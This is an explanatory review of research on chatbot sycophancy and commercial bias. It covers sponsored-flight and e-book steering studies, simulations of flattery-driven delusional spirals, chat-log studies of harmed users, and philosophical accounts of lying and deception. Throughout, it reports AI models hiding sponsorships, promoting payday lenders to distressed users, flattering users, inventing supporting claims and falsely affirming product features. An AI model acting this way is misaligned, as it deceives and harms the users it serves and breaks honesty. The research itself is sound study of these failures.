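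When a customer asked for a particular unsponsored flight, the models often brought up a sponsored alternative. The researchers detected no false statements about price, duration or stopovers in any response, but the models misled in other ways. When they brought up the alternative, they failed on average to disclose the sponsorship in 65% of cases and left out the price in 21%. Claude Opus 4.5 never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the customer wanted, but it almost never disclosed the sponsorship.

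The bias also varied with the customer, which makes it harder for customers to learn about it from one another. The models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI ones. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time according to GPT-4o, the judge in the original study. Two other judges put the figure for the same replies at 65% and 71%, so the exact rates deserve little weight. The worst result, which didn't depend on a judge, was that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted a sponsored payday lender in all 200 trials when a user in financial distress asked for help.

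In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 real customers choose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot running one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A randomly chosen fifth of the books were sponsored. The detection score in the table is the share of sponsored books among those a participant thought the system had promoted, averaged across participants. People who noticed no bias count as zero.

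| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

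The chatbots rarely made things up outright. They praised nearly all the sponsored books, but praise didn't predict which conversations would succeed, perhaps because it hardly varied. The best predictors were caveats about the other books and flat, brief descriptions of them. The chatbots chose these tactics themselves, so the link may not be causal.

The warning and labels did not significantly change what people chose. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the labels but did not use them to judge the chatbot's arguments. Another possible reason is that the labels marked only the sponsored books, while much of the distortion was in the descriptions of the others. A reader who discounted the praise for every labelled book would still have believed the caveats about the unlabelled ones.

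It isn't clear that the steering left these participants worse off. When offered $1 in place of their book, 30% to 39% kept it, with no significant differences between the groups. After learning which books were sponsored, a net 5% or so of those in the persuasion groups switched to the dollar. But the researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so there was no reason to expect them to be worse than the others, unlike the overpriced flights. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) likewise warns against using the choice of a sponsored product to measure harm to the buyer.

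### Why selective truth is hard to discount

Schauer and Zeckhauser (2009), in *Paltering*, argue that paltering, or misleading people with true statements, may do more harm overall than lying. A lie contains a false statement, so others can check it and punish the liar, while a palterer who is caught can claim to have been misunderstood. This gives people who want to deceive a good reason to palter. Schauer and Zeckhauser present their claim as a conjecture because nobody has counted how often people palter. They say inflated letters of recommendation, by contrast, do little harm because readers know the custom and discount the praise.

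A reader can decode an inflated letter because the exaggeration is on the page, but to decode an omission, the user has to draw the right conclusion from silence. Suppose half of all vacuum cleaners have a certain filter, and an assistant mentions the filter only when its list confirms that a model has it. If the list has this information for 90% of models, silence should lower the user's confidence that a model has the filter from 50% to 9%. If the list covers only half of them, confidence should fall to 33%. Even a user who knows that the assistant hides bad news must also notice that it didn't mention the filter and know how much information it has.

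Asking directly removes some of this uncertainty. Maier, Sopa and colleagues added a short request to the customer's message, asking the assistant to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. The open-weight models' rate of recommending the sponsored flight fell from 47% to 1%, and the OpenAI models' rate fell from 53% to zero. Much of the drop came from the price rule, since asking for the cheapest acceptable flight without requesting a table lowered the open-weight rate to 2%. But a customer who doesn't yet know what matters in a vacuum cleaner can't give such a rule.

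Asking direct questions helps only if the assistant answers truthfully. The flight assistants seem to have stated the facts correctly, so a table could show what their recommendations obscured. The customers in the Llama experiment asked directly about the feature they needed, and when the product lacked it, the trained assistant told them 68% of the time that the product had it.

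## Why can flattery mislead a user who expects it?

A user who knows that a chatbot sometimes flatters still can't tell which of its agreeable replies are flattery, so they have to discount all of them and can only estimate by how much. In one set of simulations, a chatbot that always flattered left half of its unsuspecting users almost certain of something false. Flattery misled far fewer of the users who knew about it, but it still misled some.

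### A rule that depends on the user's opinion

The shop assistant in the last section tended to say yes whatever the product was like, whereas a sycophantic adviser's answer depends on the user's opinion. Its reporting rule, *p*(*r* | *s*, *u*), gives the probability of a report *r* when the state is *s* and the user has voiced the opinion *u*.

If the adviser always agrees, two people with opposite opinions of the same business plan will both hear that they are right. The adviser's report just repeats the user's own opinion, *u*, so it gives the user no new information about the plan.

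*BASIL* (2025) detects sycophancy by asking a model for a probability before and after the user gives an opinion. If the answer rises from 0.70 to 0.95 without new evidence, the model's output is sycophantic, whatever the internal cause. But a knowledgeable user's opinion can be evidence, so some change may be reasonable.

Most sycophantic advisers agree only some of the time. Suppose an undecided user guesses whether a plan will make a profit. With probability *π*, the adviser agrees without considering the plan, and otherwise it tells the truth. The adviser disagrees only when the guess is wrong, so its disagreement is reliable, like a "sell" from a stock analyst who may be biased toward "buy". Agreement raises the user's confidence in the guess from 50% to 1/(1 + *π*).

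| Share of replies that flatter (*π*) | Confidence after agreement | Information (bits) | Information if flattery were labelled (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.31 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 53% | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

When *π* is 0.5, half of the replies are honest, and each would give the user one bit of information if the user could identify it. The user gets only 0.31 bits per reply on average, because an honest "yes" looks the same as one given as flattery. A user who knows how much an adviser constantly exaggerates can subtract that amount, but a user who knows *π* exactly still can't tell which "yes" replies are honest.

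### A hundred rounds with a flatterer

In early 2025, an accountant named Eugene Torres, who had no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to test whether flattery alone could produce this kind of false certainty.

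In their example, the user wonders whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and the truth is that they are safe. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices one of the two opinions, choosing at random in proportion to their current belief. A user who is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous says so 60% of the time.
2. The bot sees two pieces of evidence, such as news headlines. Each points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5.
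3. With probability *π*, the bot flatters by making the claim that best supports the user's opinion, even if it has to invent it. Otherwise, it picks one of the two headlines at random and reports it accurately.
4. The user revises their belief by Bayes' rule.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of 11 values of *π*, from 0 to 1. Each user started at even odds on whether vaccines are dangerous, and the researchers counted how many users ever became 99% confident that they are.

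An unsuspecting user assumes that *π* is 0. Each claim of danger multiplies their odds on danger by (3/5)/(2/5) = 1.5, and each claim of safety divides them by 1.5. To reach 99% confidence in danger, the user must hear 12 more claims of danger than of safety, since 1.5¹² is about 130 and 1.5¹¹ is about 86. Flattery gets the user there faster through a feedback loop. If the user says "dangerous" first and the bot agrees, the user's belief in danger rises to 60%, which makes them more likely to say "dangerous" again.

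When the bot always flatters, nothing in its replies favours the truth, and half of the users become confident of the falsehood. The other rates in this table are calculated from the paper's settings:

| Share of replies that flatter | Bot can invent facts | Bot can report only true facts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 31% | 5% |
| 100% | 50% | 15% |

Even an honest bot misleads a few users, because the evidence sometimes points the wrong way by chance. In the simulations, a bot that flattered in one reply in ten misled significantly more. Chandra and colleagues also tested a bot that invented claims at random instead of following the user's opinion. It misled users too, but significantly fewer than the flattering bot at every rate above 0.

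The last column of the table shows that a bot can mislead users just by choosing which true headlines to report. If the user says "dangerous", at least one of the two headlines supports that opinion 64% of the time, so a flattering bot can report a supporting headline that often. An honest bot would do so only 40% of the time. A user who leans toward the wrong view will therefore hear mostly support for it, even though every headline is genuine.

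### What changes when the user knows

Chandra and colleagues then simulated an informed user, who knows how the bot chooses its replies but not how often it flatters. This user at first treats every value of *π* from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and learns about *π* and vaccines together.

A user who expects flattery gives agreement little weight. At first they expect half of the replies to be flattery. If they say vaccines are dangerous, they expect the bot to agree with probability 0.8 if that is true and 0.7 if vaccines are safe. Agreement therefore raises their belief in danger only from 50% to 53%. Disagreement lowers it to 40%, just as it would with a bot they knew to be honest, because a bot that can invent facts never disagrees when it is flattering.

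Informed users reached false certainty much less often than unsuspecting ones at every level of flattery (*π*). But when the bot could invent facts and *π* was between 0.1 and 0.5, they still reached it significantly more often than with an honest bot. At higher levels, the rate fell because the flattery became easy to detect.

Limiting the bot to true facts, which protects unsuspecting users, made things worse for informed ones. The rate rose with *π* and was significantly above the honest-bot level from 0.2 upwards. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective truths leave fainter statistical traces. The model's settings support this explanation:

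| Bot | Contradicts a wrong opinion | Contradicts a right opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 60% | 40% |
| Always flatters, true facts only | 36% | 16% |
| Always flatters, can invent facts | 0% | 0% |

A user would quickly notice a bot that never disagreed, but one that disagrees now and then could pass for honest.

The table also shows that the bot contradicts a wrong opinion more often than a right one, unless it always flatters with invented facts. A user who kept arguing each side in turn could therefore eventually work out which is true from how often the bot objected to each. The simulated users do this less and less as they grow confident, because they voice the opinion they hold and so seldom test the other side. The method also assumes that the bot is equally likely to flatter either opinion, which may not be true of a real chatbot.

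### How often can an ideal reasoner be wrong?

In the worst case, half of users end up deluded. They are the "ideal Bayesians" of the paper's title only in the sense that they apply Bayes' rule correctly. They start from the false assumption that the bot never flatters, and they are so certain of it that no amount of suspicious agreement could change their minds.

A reasoner whose model of the bot is correct is much better protected. Let *L* be the probability of everything the bot has said if the falsehood were true, divided by the probability of the same statements given the actual truth. For a user who started at even odds, *L* is the current odds on the falsehood, so being at least 99% confident of it means that *L* is at least 99.

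Suppose the next reply *x* has probability *p*(*x*) given the truth and *q*(*x*) given the falsehood. Hearing it multiplies *L* by *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*). Since replies actually occur with probability *p*(*x*), the average multiplier is

Σ *p*(*x*) · *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*) = Σ *q*(*x*) = 1.

(If some replies are possible only under the falsehood, the average is below 1, which strengthens the result.) *L* therefore behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with £1 and stops on reaching £99 still has £1 on average, so they reach £99 at most one time in 99. This is a case of *Ville's inequality*. So a user with a correct model reaches 99% confidence in a falsehood at most 1.01% of the time, however long the conversation lasts.

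The limit applies to the rate averaged over the user's initial beliefs about *π*, because *p* and *q* are averages over the values of *π* that the user considers possible. The rate can be higher at a particular value. If a user thought 11 values equally likely, the rate at one of them could in principle reach 11%, but only if it were zero at the other ten.

The paper's results are consistent with this limit. Chandra and colleagues write that informing users and restricting the bot to facts can in some cases reduce the problem to "small increases above the baseline of an always-impartial bot". So flattery can make an ideal reasoner wrong more often, but people who are 99% sure should expect to be wrong about one time in a hundred even without it.

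This protects real people less than it seems to. Someone who greatly underestimates how often a chatbot flatters is closer to the unsuspecting user than to the informed one. Small increases also matter when a chatbot has many users. Chandra and colleagues quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people.

### The prosecutor and the judge

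Chandra and colleagues compare their result with *Bayesian persuasion*, which the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011. In the standard example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. A prosecutor who wants convictions designs the investigation in advance and must report its result truthfully.

Suppose the investigation implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it implicates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows all this, correctly concludes that each implicated defendant is 50% likely to be guilty, and convicts all 60. A perfectly accurate investigation would have produced only 30 convictions.

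The judge's beliefs still average 30%, since the judge assigns a 50% chance of guilt to 60% of defendants and zero to the rest. The prosecutor can change how often the judge's belief reaches the threshold for conviction, but not the average. A stricter threshold reduces the number of convictions the prosecutor can get. If the judge required 99% certainty, the prosecutor could get at most 30.3 convictions per 100 defendants, and only 0.3 of them would be innocent.

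With even odds and a threshold of 99%, the same method exactly reaches the limit from Ville's inequality. An adviser who knew the truth could make a claim every time it was true and one time in 99 when it was false. An informed user would then be right to believe the claim with 99% confidence each time the adviser made it.

The analogy is exact for a user who knows *π*. Like the judge, this user knows the reporting rule and so can't be misled on average, but the choice of rule affects how often they become confident of something false. For a user who is unsure of *π*, the average is preserved only across the values of *π* they consider possible. Unlike the prosecutor, who always wants a conviction, the flatterer supports whichever opinion the user voices and doesn't need to know the truth.

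### Examples that fit the user's theory

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes sycophancy as biased sampling of evidence. In its model, a user tells a chatbot their current hypothesis, and the chatbot produces examples that would be typical if the hypothesis were true. The user mistakes these for examples drawn from the real world.

They prove that such examples leave users' beliefs unchanged on average. Suppose the user gives each hypothesis *h* a probability *p*(*h*) and voices hypotheses in those proportions. An example *d* then turns up with probability *p*(*d*) = Σ *p*(*d* | *h*) · *p*(*h*), which is just how often the user expected to see it. The average belief in *h* after the example is

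Σ *p*(*d*) · [*p*(*d* | *h*) · *p*(*h*)/*p*(*d*)] = *p*(*h*),

where the sum runs over all possible examples.

Individual users nevertheless become increasingly certain of one hypothesis or another. If users' average belief never changes and everyone ends up nearly certain, the share who settle on each hypothesis must equal the probability they gave it at the start. A user who starts out 80% confident of the truth therefore has a one in five chance of ending up nearly certain of something false.

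Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people think of a narrower one, such as "even numbers going up by two". Over three rounds, participants told a chatbot running GPT-5.1 their guess and how confident they were, and it showed them another sequence.

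| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A chatbot with no special instructions had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. Even a true example such as 8, 10, 12 could mislead participants, because it fits both the real rule and the narrower guess.

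The choice of examples may matter more than the compliments. A fifth group used a chatbot instructed to validate their thinking enthusiastically, and 11.8% of them found the rule, about twice the share in the group with the default chatbot, though that difference could be due to chance. The puzzle also exaggerates the problem, because the real rule was broader than the obvious guess, which makes confirming examples especially unhelpful. Nobody warned the participants about flattery, so they resemble Chandra and colleagues' unsuspecting users more than the informed ones.

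### Flattery about personal conflicts

People also ask chatbots whether they behaved well, and usually nobody can check the answer. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On Reddit posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time. The models included GPT-4o and the Llama-3 family, so these rates may not apply to current models.

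The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where most people would blame them, and read a reply that supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not.

| Effect of the sycophantic version | Imagined conflicts | Real conflict |
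|---|---|---|
| Feeling "in the right" | +62% and +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% and −21% | −10% |

Participants trusted the sycophantic version more and were more eager to use it again. Flattery had a stronger influence on those who thought an adviser was objective, as one would expect if they didn't discount it. Telling participants whether a reply came from a person or an AI made no significant difference, but this doesn't show whether warning them about flattery would. In the imagined conflicts, the sycophantic reply was compared with a critical one, so part of the effect may come from the criticism making people more willing to apologise.

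### When users suspect flattery and carry on

Chandra and colleagues report that Torres's delusions continued even after he came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him. The same happened to Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a mathematical discovery with a chatbot's help. The researchers also cite several studies in which some people who noticed flattery became more sceptical, while others thought it was justified or even welcomed it.

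Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. A language model labelled the messages, and its labels matched the majority view of human raters 78% of the time in a test sample. It found signs of sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages, but this broad category includes summarising what the user has just said, which good listeners also do. It also found that 37.5% of the chatbots' messages attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas, which is more telling.

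The study had no comparison group, and everyone in it had come to harm, so it can't show how often flattery leads to delusions or that flattery caused the ones it reports.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used the order of messages in 19 such users' logs to estimate who was influencing whom. The chatbots' earlier delusional messages had the largest effect. On average, they roughly tripled the odds that the next chatbot message would also endorse a delusion, while the user's earlier messages raised those odds by about 27%. The user's influence was stronger at first but halved in less than one chatbot turn, whereas the chatbot's influence on itself took about two and a half turns to halve.

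An unmeasured factor could also produce these timing patterns. If they do reflect influence, a chatbot's replies depend on the earlier conversation as well as on the user's current opinion. In that case, the chatbot might keep agreeing with a user's earlier view after they begin to doubt it, and the user would do better to test those doubts in a new conversation.

### How common is sycophancy now?

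Chandra and colleagues roughly estimate *π* at 50% to 70% for leading models, based on a 2025 study by Fanous and colleagues. This estimate is probably too high for ordinary use. Fanous and colleagues challenged models' answers to mathematical and medical questions and counted 58.2% of cases as sycophantic, but Batista and Griffiths note that the models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7%.

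Anthropic's figures for real conversations are lower. The company, quoted by Willison (2026), reports sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. It used an automatic classifier to assess whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged and gave praise in proportion to merit. The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality, so a user who had learned how far to trust Claude on other subjects would trust it too much on these. These percentages do not directly estimate *π*, the share of individual replies that ignore the facts.

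Serious cases are much rarer. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 and judged that about one in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality. Among conversations with moderate or severe potential, the most common mechanism was sycophantic validation and outright fabrication was rare, so a filter for false statements would miss much of the problem. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, so training on such ratings could make the flattery worse.

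## Is a lie that everyone discounts still deception?

If an adviser always adds two points to a score and every user subtracts them, the adviser's reports are false but nobody forms a false belief. Under one set of definitions, this adviser lies without deceiving. But under those definitions, an adviser whose answers are worthless doesn't deceive either, as long as users ignore the answers.

### Lying, deceiving and damaging

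Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, defines three properties that a report can have separately:

- It is a *lie* if it is false by the accepted meaning of its words. Giving a 7 to a plan worth 5 is a lie, whatever the user makes of it.
- It is *deceptive* if it leaves the user's beliefs further from the truth than another available report would have done.
- It is *damaging* if it leads the user to a worse decision than another available report would have done.

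"Further from the truth" has an exact meaning here. Let *μ*(· | *r*) stand for the probabilities that the adviser expects the user to give to the various states after hearing *r*. If the true state is *s*, the report *r* is deceptive when there is another report *r*′ such that

*μ*(· | *r*) = *λ* · *μ*(· | *r*′) + (1 − *λ*) · *ρ*,

where *λ* is at least 0 but less than 1, and *ρ* is a set of probabilities that gives the true state no chance at all. In words, the user's beliefs after *r* are a mixture of what they would have believed after *r*′ and something completely wrong. The alternative *r*′ must leave the true state with some probability.

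Take the earlier adviser who approves every profitable plan and also 60% of the unprofitable ones, when 30% of plans are profitable. An informed user puts the chance of a profit at 42% after a "yes" and at zero after a "no". Suppose the adviser says "yes" to an unprofitable plan. If we write the user's beliefs as (profit, loss), then

(0.42, 0.58) = 0.58 · (0, 1) + 0.42 · (1, 0).

The user would have believed (0, 1) after a "no". The belief (1, 0) is certainty of a profit, which is completely wrong. The "yes" is therefore deceptive as well as a lie. The user is deceived despite knowing exactly how often the adviser lies and applying Bayes' rule correctly, because they can't tell which "yes" is the lie.

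Whether the "yes" is also damaging depends on the user's decision. Suppose the user can buy a ticket that pays £1 if the plan makes a profit. If the ticket costs 40p, they buy it after a "yes" and lose 40p that they would have kept after a "no". If it costs 50p, they wouldn't buy it after either answer, so the deception does no damage. Deception can even be kind, as when a doctor hides the details of a terminal diagnosis to spare a patient.

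### Why decoded and ignored reports are not deceptive

An invertible rule leaves an informed user certain of the true state. No other report could bring their beliefs closer to the truth, so none of the adviser's reports deceives them. Sobel's examples are sellers who inflate their claims and referees who overstate a candidate's abilities. If the audience expects the exaggeration and fully discounts it, the claims are lies but not deceptive, and are sometimes called *puffery*. The same report of 7 for a plan worth 5 does deceive a literal user, who would have believed the truth if the adviser had said 5.

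A user who ignores the adviser can't be deceived either. If their beliefs are the same whatever the adviser says, no report can leave them further from the truth than any other. The coin-tosser therefore never deceives an informed user, who ignores its reports.

An adviser who praises every plan avoids deception only if the user would ignore every report it could send, including those it never sends. A user who has learned to ignore the praise might still believe a criticism. In that case, praising a bad plan is deceptive, because the adviser could have criticised the plan and the user would have listened.

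### Two different wrongs

The table shows what four advisers do over 100 plans, 30 of them profitable, for an informed user who can buy the 40p ticket each time:

| Adviser | Lies | Deceptive reports | User's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth | 0 | 0 | £18.00 |
| Always says the opposite | 100 | 0 | £18.00 |
| Approves all profitable plans and 60% of the others | 42 | 42 | £1.20 |
| Tosses a coin | 50 (on average) | 0 | £0 |

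An adviser can deceive users less often while becoming less useful to them. The adviser that deceives users 42 times is worth slightly more to them than the coin-tosser, which never deceives them. If the deceptive adviser started approving every plan and users stopped listening, its deceptive reports would fall from 42 to zero, but users would no longer gain anything from its advice.

One way to address this apparent fault in the definition is to use the user's prior belief as the baseline, so that a report is deceptive if it leaves the user's beliefs less accurate than before. But that wouldn't count as deceptive the coin-tosser, whose answers leave beliefs unchanged, or an adviser who tells part of the truth when it could credibly tell all of it. Sobel rejects this baseline, partly because an adviser might then be unable to avoid deceiving someone who misreads everything it says.

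A better explanation is that deception and loss of information are different wrongs. Sobel's definition asks us to change one report while holding fixed how the user interprets reports. Mutual information and Blackwell's theorem compare whole reporting rules, assuming the user understands each rule. The adviser who tosses a coin can't help by changing a single answer, because the user wouldn't believe it. But the user would have been £18 better off if the adviser had followed a truthful rule and the user had known this. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, similarly distinguish deceiving people from merely preventing them from learning more, which the philosopher Thomas Carson calls "keeping someone in the dark".

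### The argument that a discounted lie is no lie

Some people would go further than Sobel and deny that a decoded exaggeration is even a lie. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A report means whatever it indicates in practice.
2. In practice, this adviser gives a 7 to plans worth 5 and to no others.
3. So a 7 from this adviser means that the plan is worth 5.
4. The plan is worth 5, so the report is true.

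Zack Davis explores this line of thought in *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, using models in which a sender and a receiver start with meaningless signals and gradually learn to use them. In these models, a signal's meaning is just how it changes the receiver's probabilities. Suppose someone says "dog" to a child while pointing at a dog 80% of the time and at a tree 20% of the time. The model seems to favour reading the word as "a dog with probability 0.8 and a tree with probability 0.2", in which case the speaker never lies.

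Davis's main example is a firefly exploring a new area, which contains a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6 and otherwise nothing. At first only mates flash, so a flash makes the firefly certain of a mate. Then predators evolve to copy the flash, and fireflies that approach them get eaten. Once the prey have adapted, they take a flash to mean a mate with probability 2/3 and a predator with probability 1/3. When a predator flashes, the prey's belief in a predator now rises from 1/6 to 1/3, which is closer to the truth. Davis compares this with the question of an executive quoted in *Moral Mazes*, a study of corporate managers, who asked, "if everyone knows that we're lying, is a lie really a lie?"

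One reader replied with a counterexample. Suppose that 98% of people always tell the truth, half of them good and half evil, and that the other 2% are evil and lie. Someone who says "yes" when asked whether they are good is 96% likely to be good. The liars therefore get the trust they want, even though everyone knows how common they are.

Another reader imagined a person searching for an object that is equally likely to be north, east, south or west. Two-thirds of witnesses want to help and one-third want to hinder. When the object is in the north, a hostile witness says "south", and the searcher then assigns probability 2/3 to the south and 1/3 to the north. The searcher walks the wrong way, although their belief in the truth has risen from 1/4 to 1/3. Sobel's condition correctly classifies "south" as deceptive. The witness could have said "north", which would have led the searcher to assign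 2/3 to the north and 1/3 to the south, and the searcher's actual beliefs are an equal mixture of those beliefs and certainty that the object is in the south.

Both counterexamples depend on a mixture of honest and dishonest speakers whom the listener can't tell apart. They answer the executive's argument, since people can know that a company lies without knowing which of its statements are false. But a user who knows that an adviser always adds two knows exactly how each answer is distorted, so the counterexamples don't answer the argument about that adviser.

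### Meanings that outlast practice

That argument's weak point is its first premise. *Propositional content in signals* (Skyrms and Barrett, 2019) points out that if a signal meant whatever it indicated, no signal could be false. A false alarm call would mean "there is a predator, or I want your food", and would be true. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao) likewise defines a kind of content separate from the information a signal carries, to account for false signals.

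Skyrms and Barrett propose that signals get their meaning from situations where speaker and listener have a common interest. The words "Louis Vuitton" don't get their meaning from people selling fake handbags, even if those sellers account for most uses of the name. Likewise, a score of 7 out of 10 gets its meaning from people with no reason to inflate it, such as two partners privately comparing plans for their own business. An adviser who gives a 7 to a plan that deserves a 5 is relying on that meaning, and under that meaning the score is false.

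But accepted meanings change. *Communication Requires Common Interests or Differential Signal Costs*, also by Davis, notes that people must keep using a convention to maintain it. If the business partners also came to say 7 for plans worth 5, 7 would mean 5, and the adviser would be telling the truth. Harvard's grades may be partway through such a change, since an A for ordinary work was false by the college's official definition but perhaps not by the one students used.

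A second problem is that some users usually don't discount the lie. A newcomer who hasn't learned the adviser's habits will take a 7 at face value. In the earlier model of inflated language, an adviser who loses nothing by lying keeps exaggerating only because some users believe it. Persistent exaggeration is therefore a reason to suspect that someone still takes it literally. The small investors bought on "buy" recommendations even while large investors discounted them.

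Sobel's definition has a gap here because it depends on the beliefs the adviser *expects* users to form. By this definition, an executive who sincerely thinks everyone sees through the company's claims doesn't deceive a newcomer who believes them, even though the newcomer ends up just as wrong.

### Lies told to people who know the truth

Philosophers have a test case for whether lying requires deception. A student has openly bragged about cheating, but the dean, who fears a lawsuit, will punish only a student who confesses. The student denies this to the dean, although each knows that the other knows the truth. The denial is a *bald-faced lie*, and it protects the student without changing anyone's beliefs.

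The most common definition of lying, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, requires the speaker to intend the listener to believe the false statement. By that definition the student isn't lying. Arico and Fallis, in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics*, compare this definition with two rivals, using the student's denial and a false claim that comes with a disclaimer, such as "This plan is a 7, but I hope you won't believe me":

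| To lie, you must say something you believe is false and | Student's denial | False claim with disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| intend to deceive (traditional) | Not a lie | Probably a lie |
| guarantee that it is true (Carson) | Lie | Not a lie |
| believe that the norm against saying false things applies (Fallis) | Lie | Lie |

Ordinary speakers tend to count bald-faced lies as lies. In a 1981 experiment that Arico and Fallis describe, Linda Coleman and Paul Kay asked people to rate statements from 1 (certainly not a lie) to 7 (certainly a lie). A standard lie scored 6.96. A statement that the speaker knew was false but made without intending to deceive scored 4.70, and a false statement that the speaker believed scored 3.48. An intention to deceive thus makes a statement seem more like a lie, but people don't require it. Arico and Fallis conclude that the norm-based definition comes closest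 to everyday usage.

That definition suggests a better defence of the exaggerating adviser than the argument about meaning. Actors say false things on stage without lying because the norm against saying false things doesn't apply there. If it doesn't apply in a bazaar either, a seller's opening claim is not a lie, even though the words keep their usual meaning. But this defence works only if both sides treat the exchange as haggling. An adviser that presents its scores as honest assessments can't use it, even if its users have learned to correct for the exaggeration.

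A bald-faced lie also differs from a decoded exaggeration because the dean learns nothing from the denial, while the user learns a plan's exact value from an inflated score. *Lying, Tell-Tale Signs, and Intending to Deceive* (Krstic, 2021) discusses a closer parallel, in which Pinocchio lies knowing that his nose will grow. The lie and the nose together reveal the whole truth, and Krstic argues that Pinocchio isn't being deceptive, because he intends them to reveal it.

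People may use "deceptive" more loosely than this in everyday speech. *Bald-Faced Lies*, a survey of the debate, reports that people often judge bald-faced lies to be deceptive too, although philosophers construct the cases so that nobody is fooled.

### Deception without intention

Fireflies don't intend anything, so biologists need a definition of deception that doesn't mention intentions. The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed one in 2010. A signal is *misleading* if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. A misleading signal is *deceptive* if the sender sends it systematically and it benefits the sender while harming the receiver. Skyrms measures benefit and harm against what each side would get if the receiver knew the true state.

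Skyrms illustrates this with a game that Fallis and Lewis turn into a story about an imaginary species. Females are equally likely to be terrestrial, amphibious or aquatic. A female sends a signal about her type, and the male then chooses where to mate. Each cell of the table gives the female's payoff and then the male's:

| Type of female | On land | In water | On the beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
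| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Suppose terrestrial and amphibious females send the same signal and aquatic females send a different one. A male who receives the shared signal considers those two types equally likely. He chooses the beach for a sure 8, since guessing between land and water would give him only 5 on average. If the female is amphibious, she has deceived him by Skyrms's definition. The signal has raised the probability of a false state, terrestrial, from 1/3 to 1/2, and she gets 10 instead of 2 while he gets 8 instead of 10.

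Fallis and Lewis object that the male has only learned something true. They compare him to a player looking for a ball under one of three cups. Turning over an empty cup raises the probability of each remaining cup from 1/3 to 1/2, including the other empty one. Nobody would say this misled the player. They propose that a signal is misleading only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall.

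Fallis and Lewis also object to how Skyrms measures the sender's benefit. In one of their examples, a misleading signal gives the sender a payoff of 4, compared with 0 if the receiver knew the truth. But another signal, which conveys no information, would give the sender 12. Natural selection or learning would tend to eliminate the misleading signal, so its use might be an accident. For Fallis and Lewis, deception requires a benefit that explains why the sender keeps misleading the receiver. They don't require that the receiver be harmed, since white lies can deceive people for their own good.

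Fallis and Lewis reach the awkward conclusion that the predatory firefly is sneaky but not deceptive once its prey have adapted, because a flash then only rules out an empty area. Skyrms and Barrett call the flash deceptive because they take its meaning from encounters between willing mates, so it still means "I am ready to mate".

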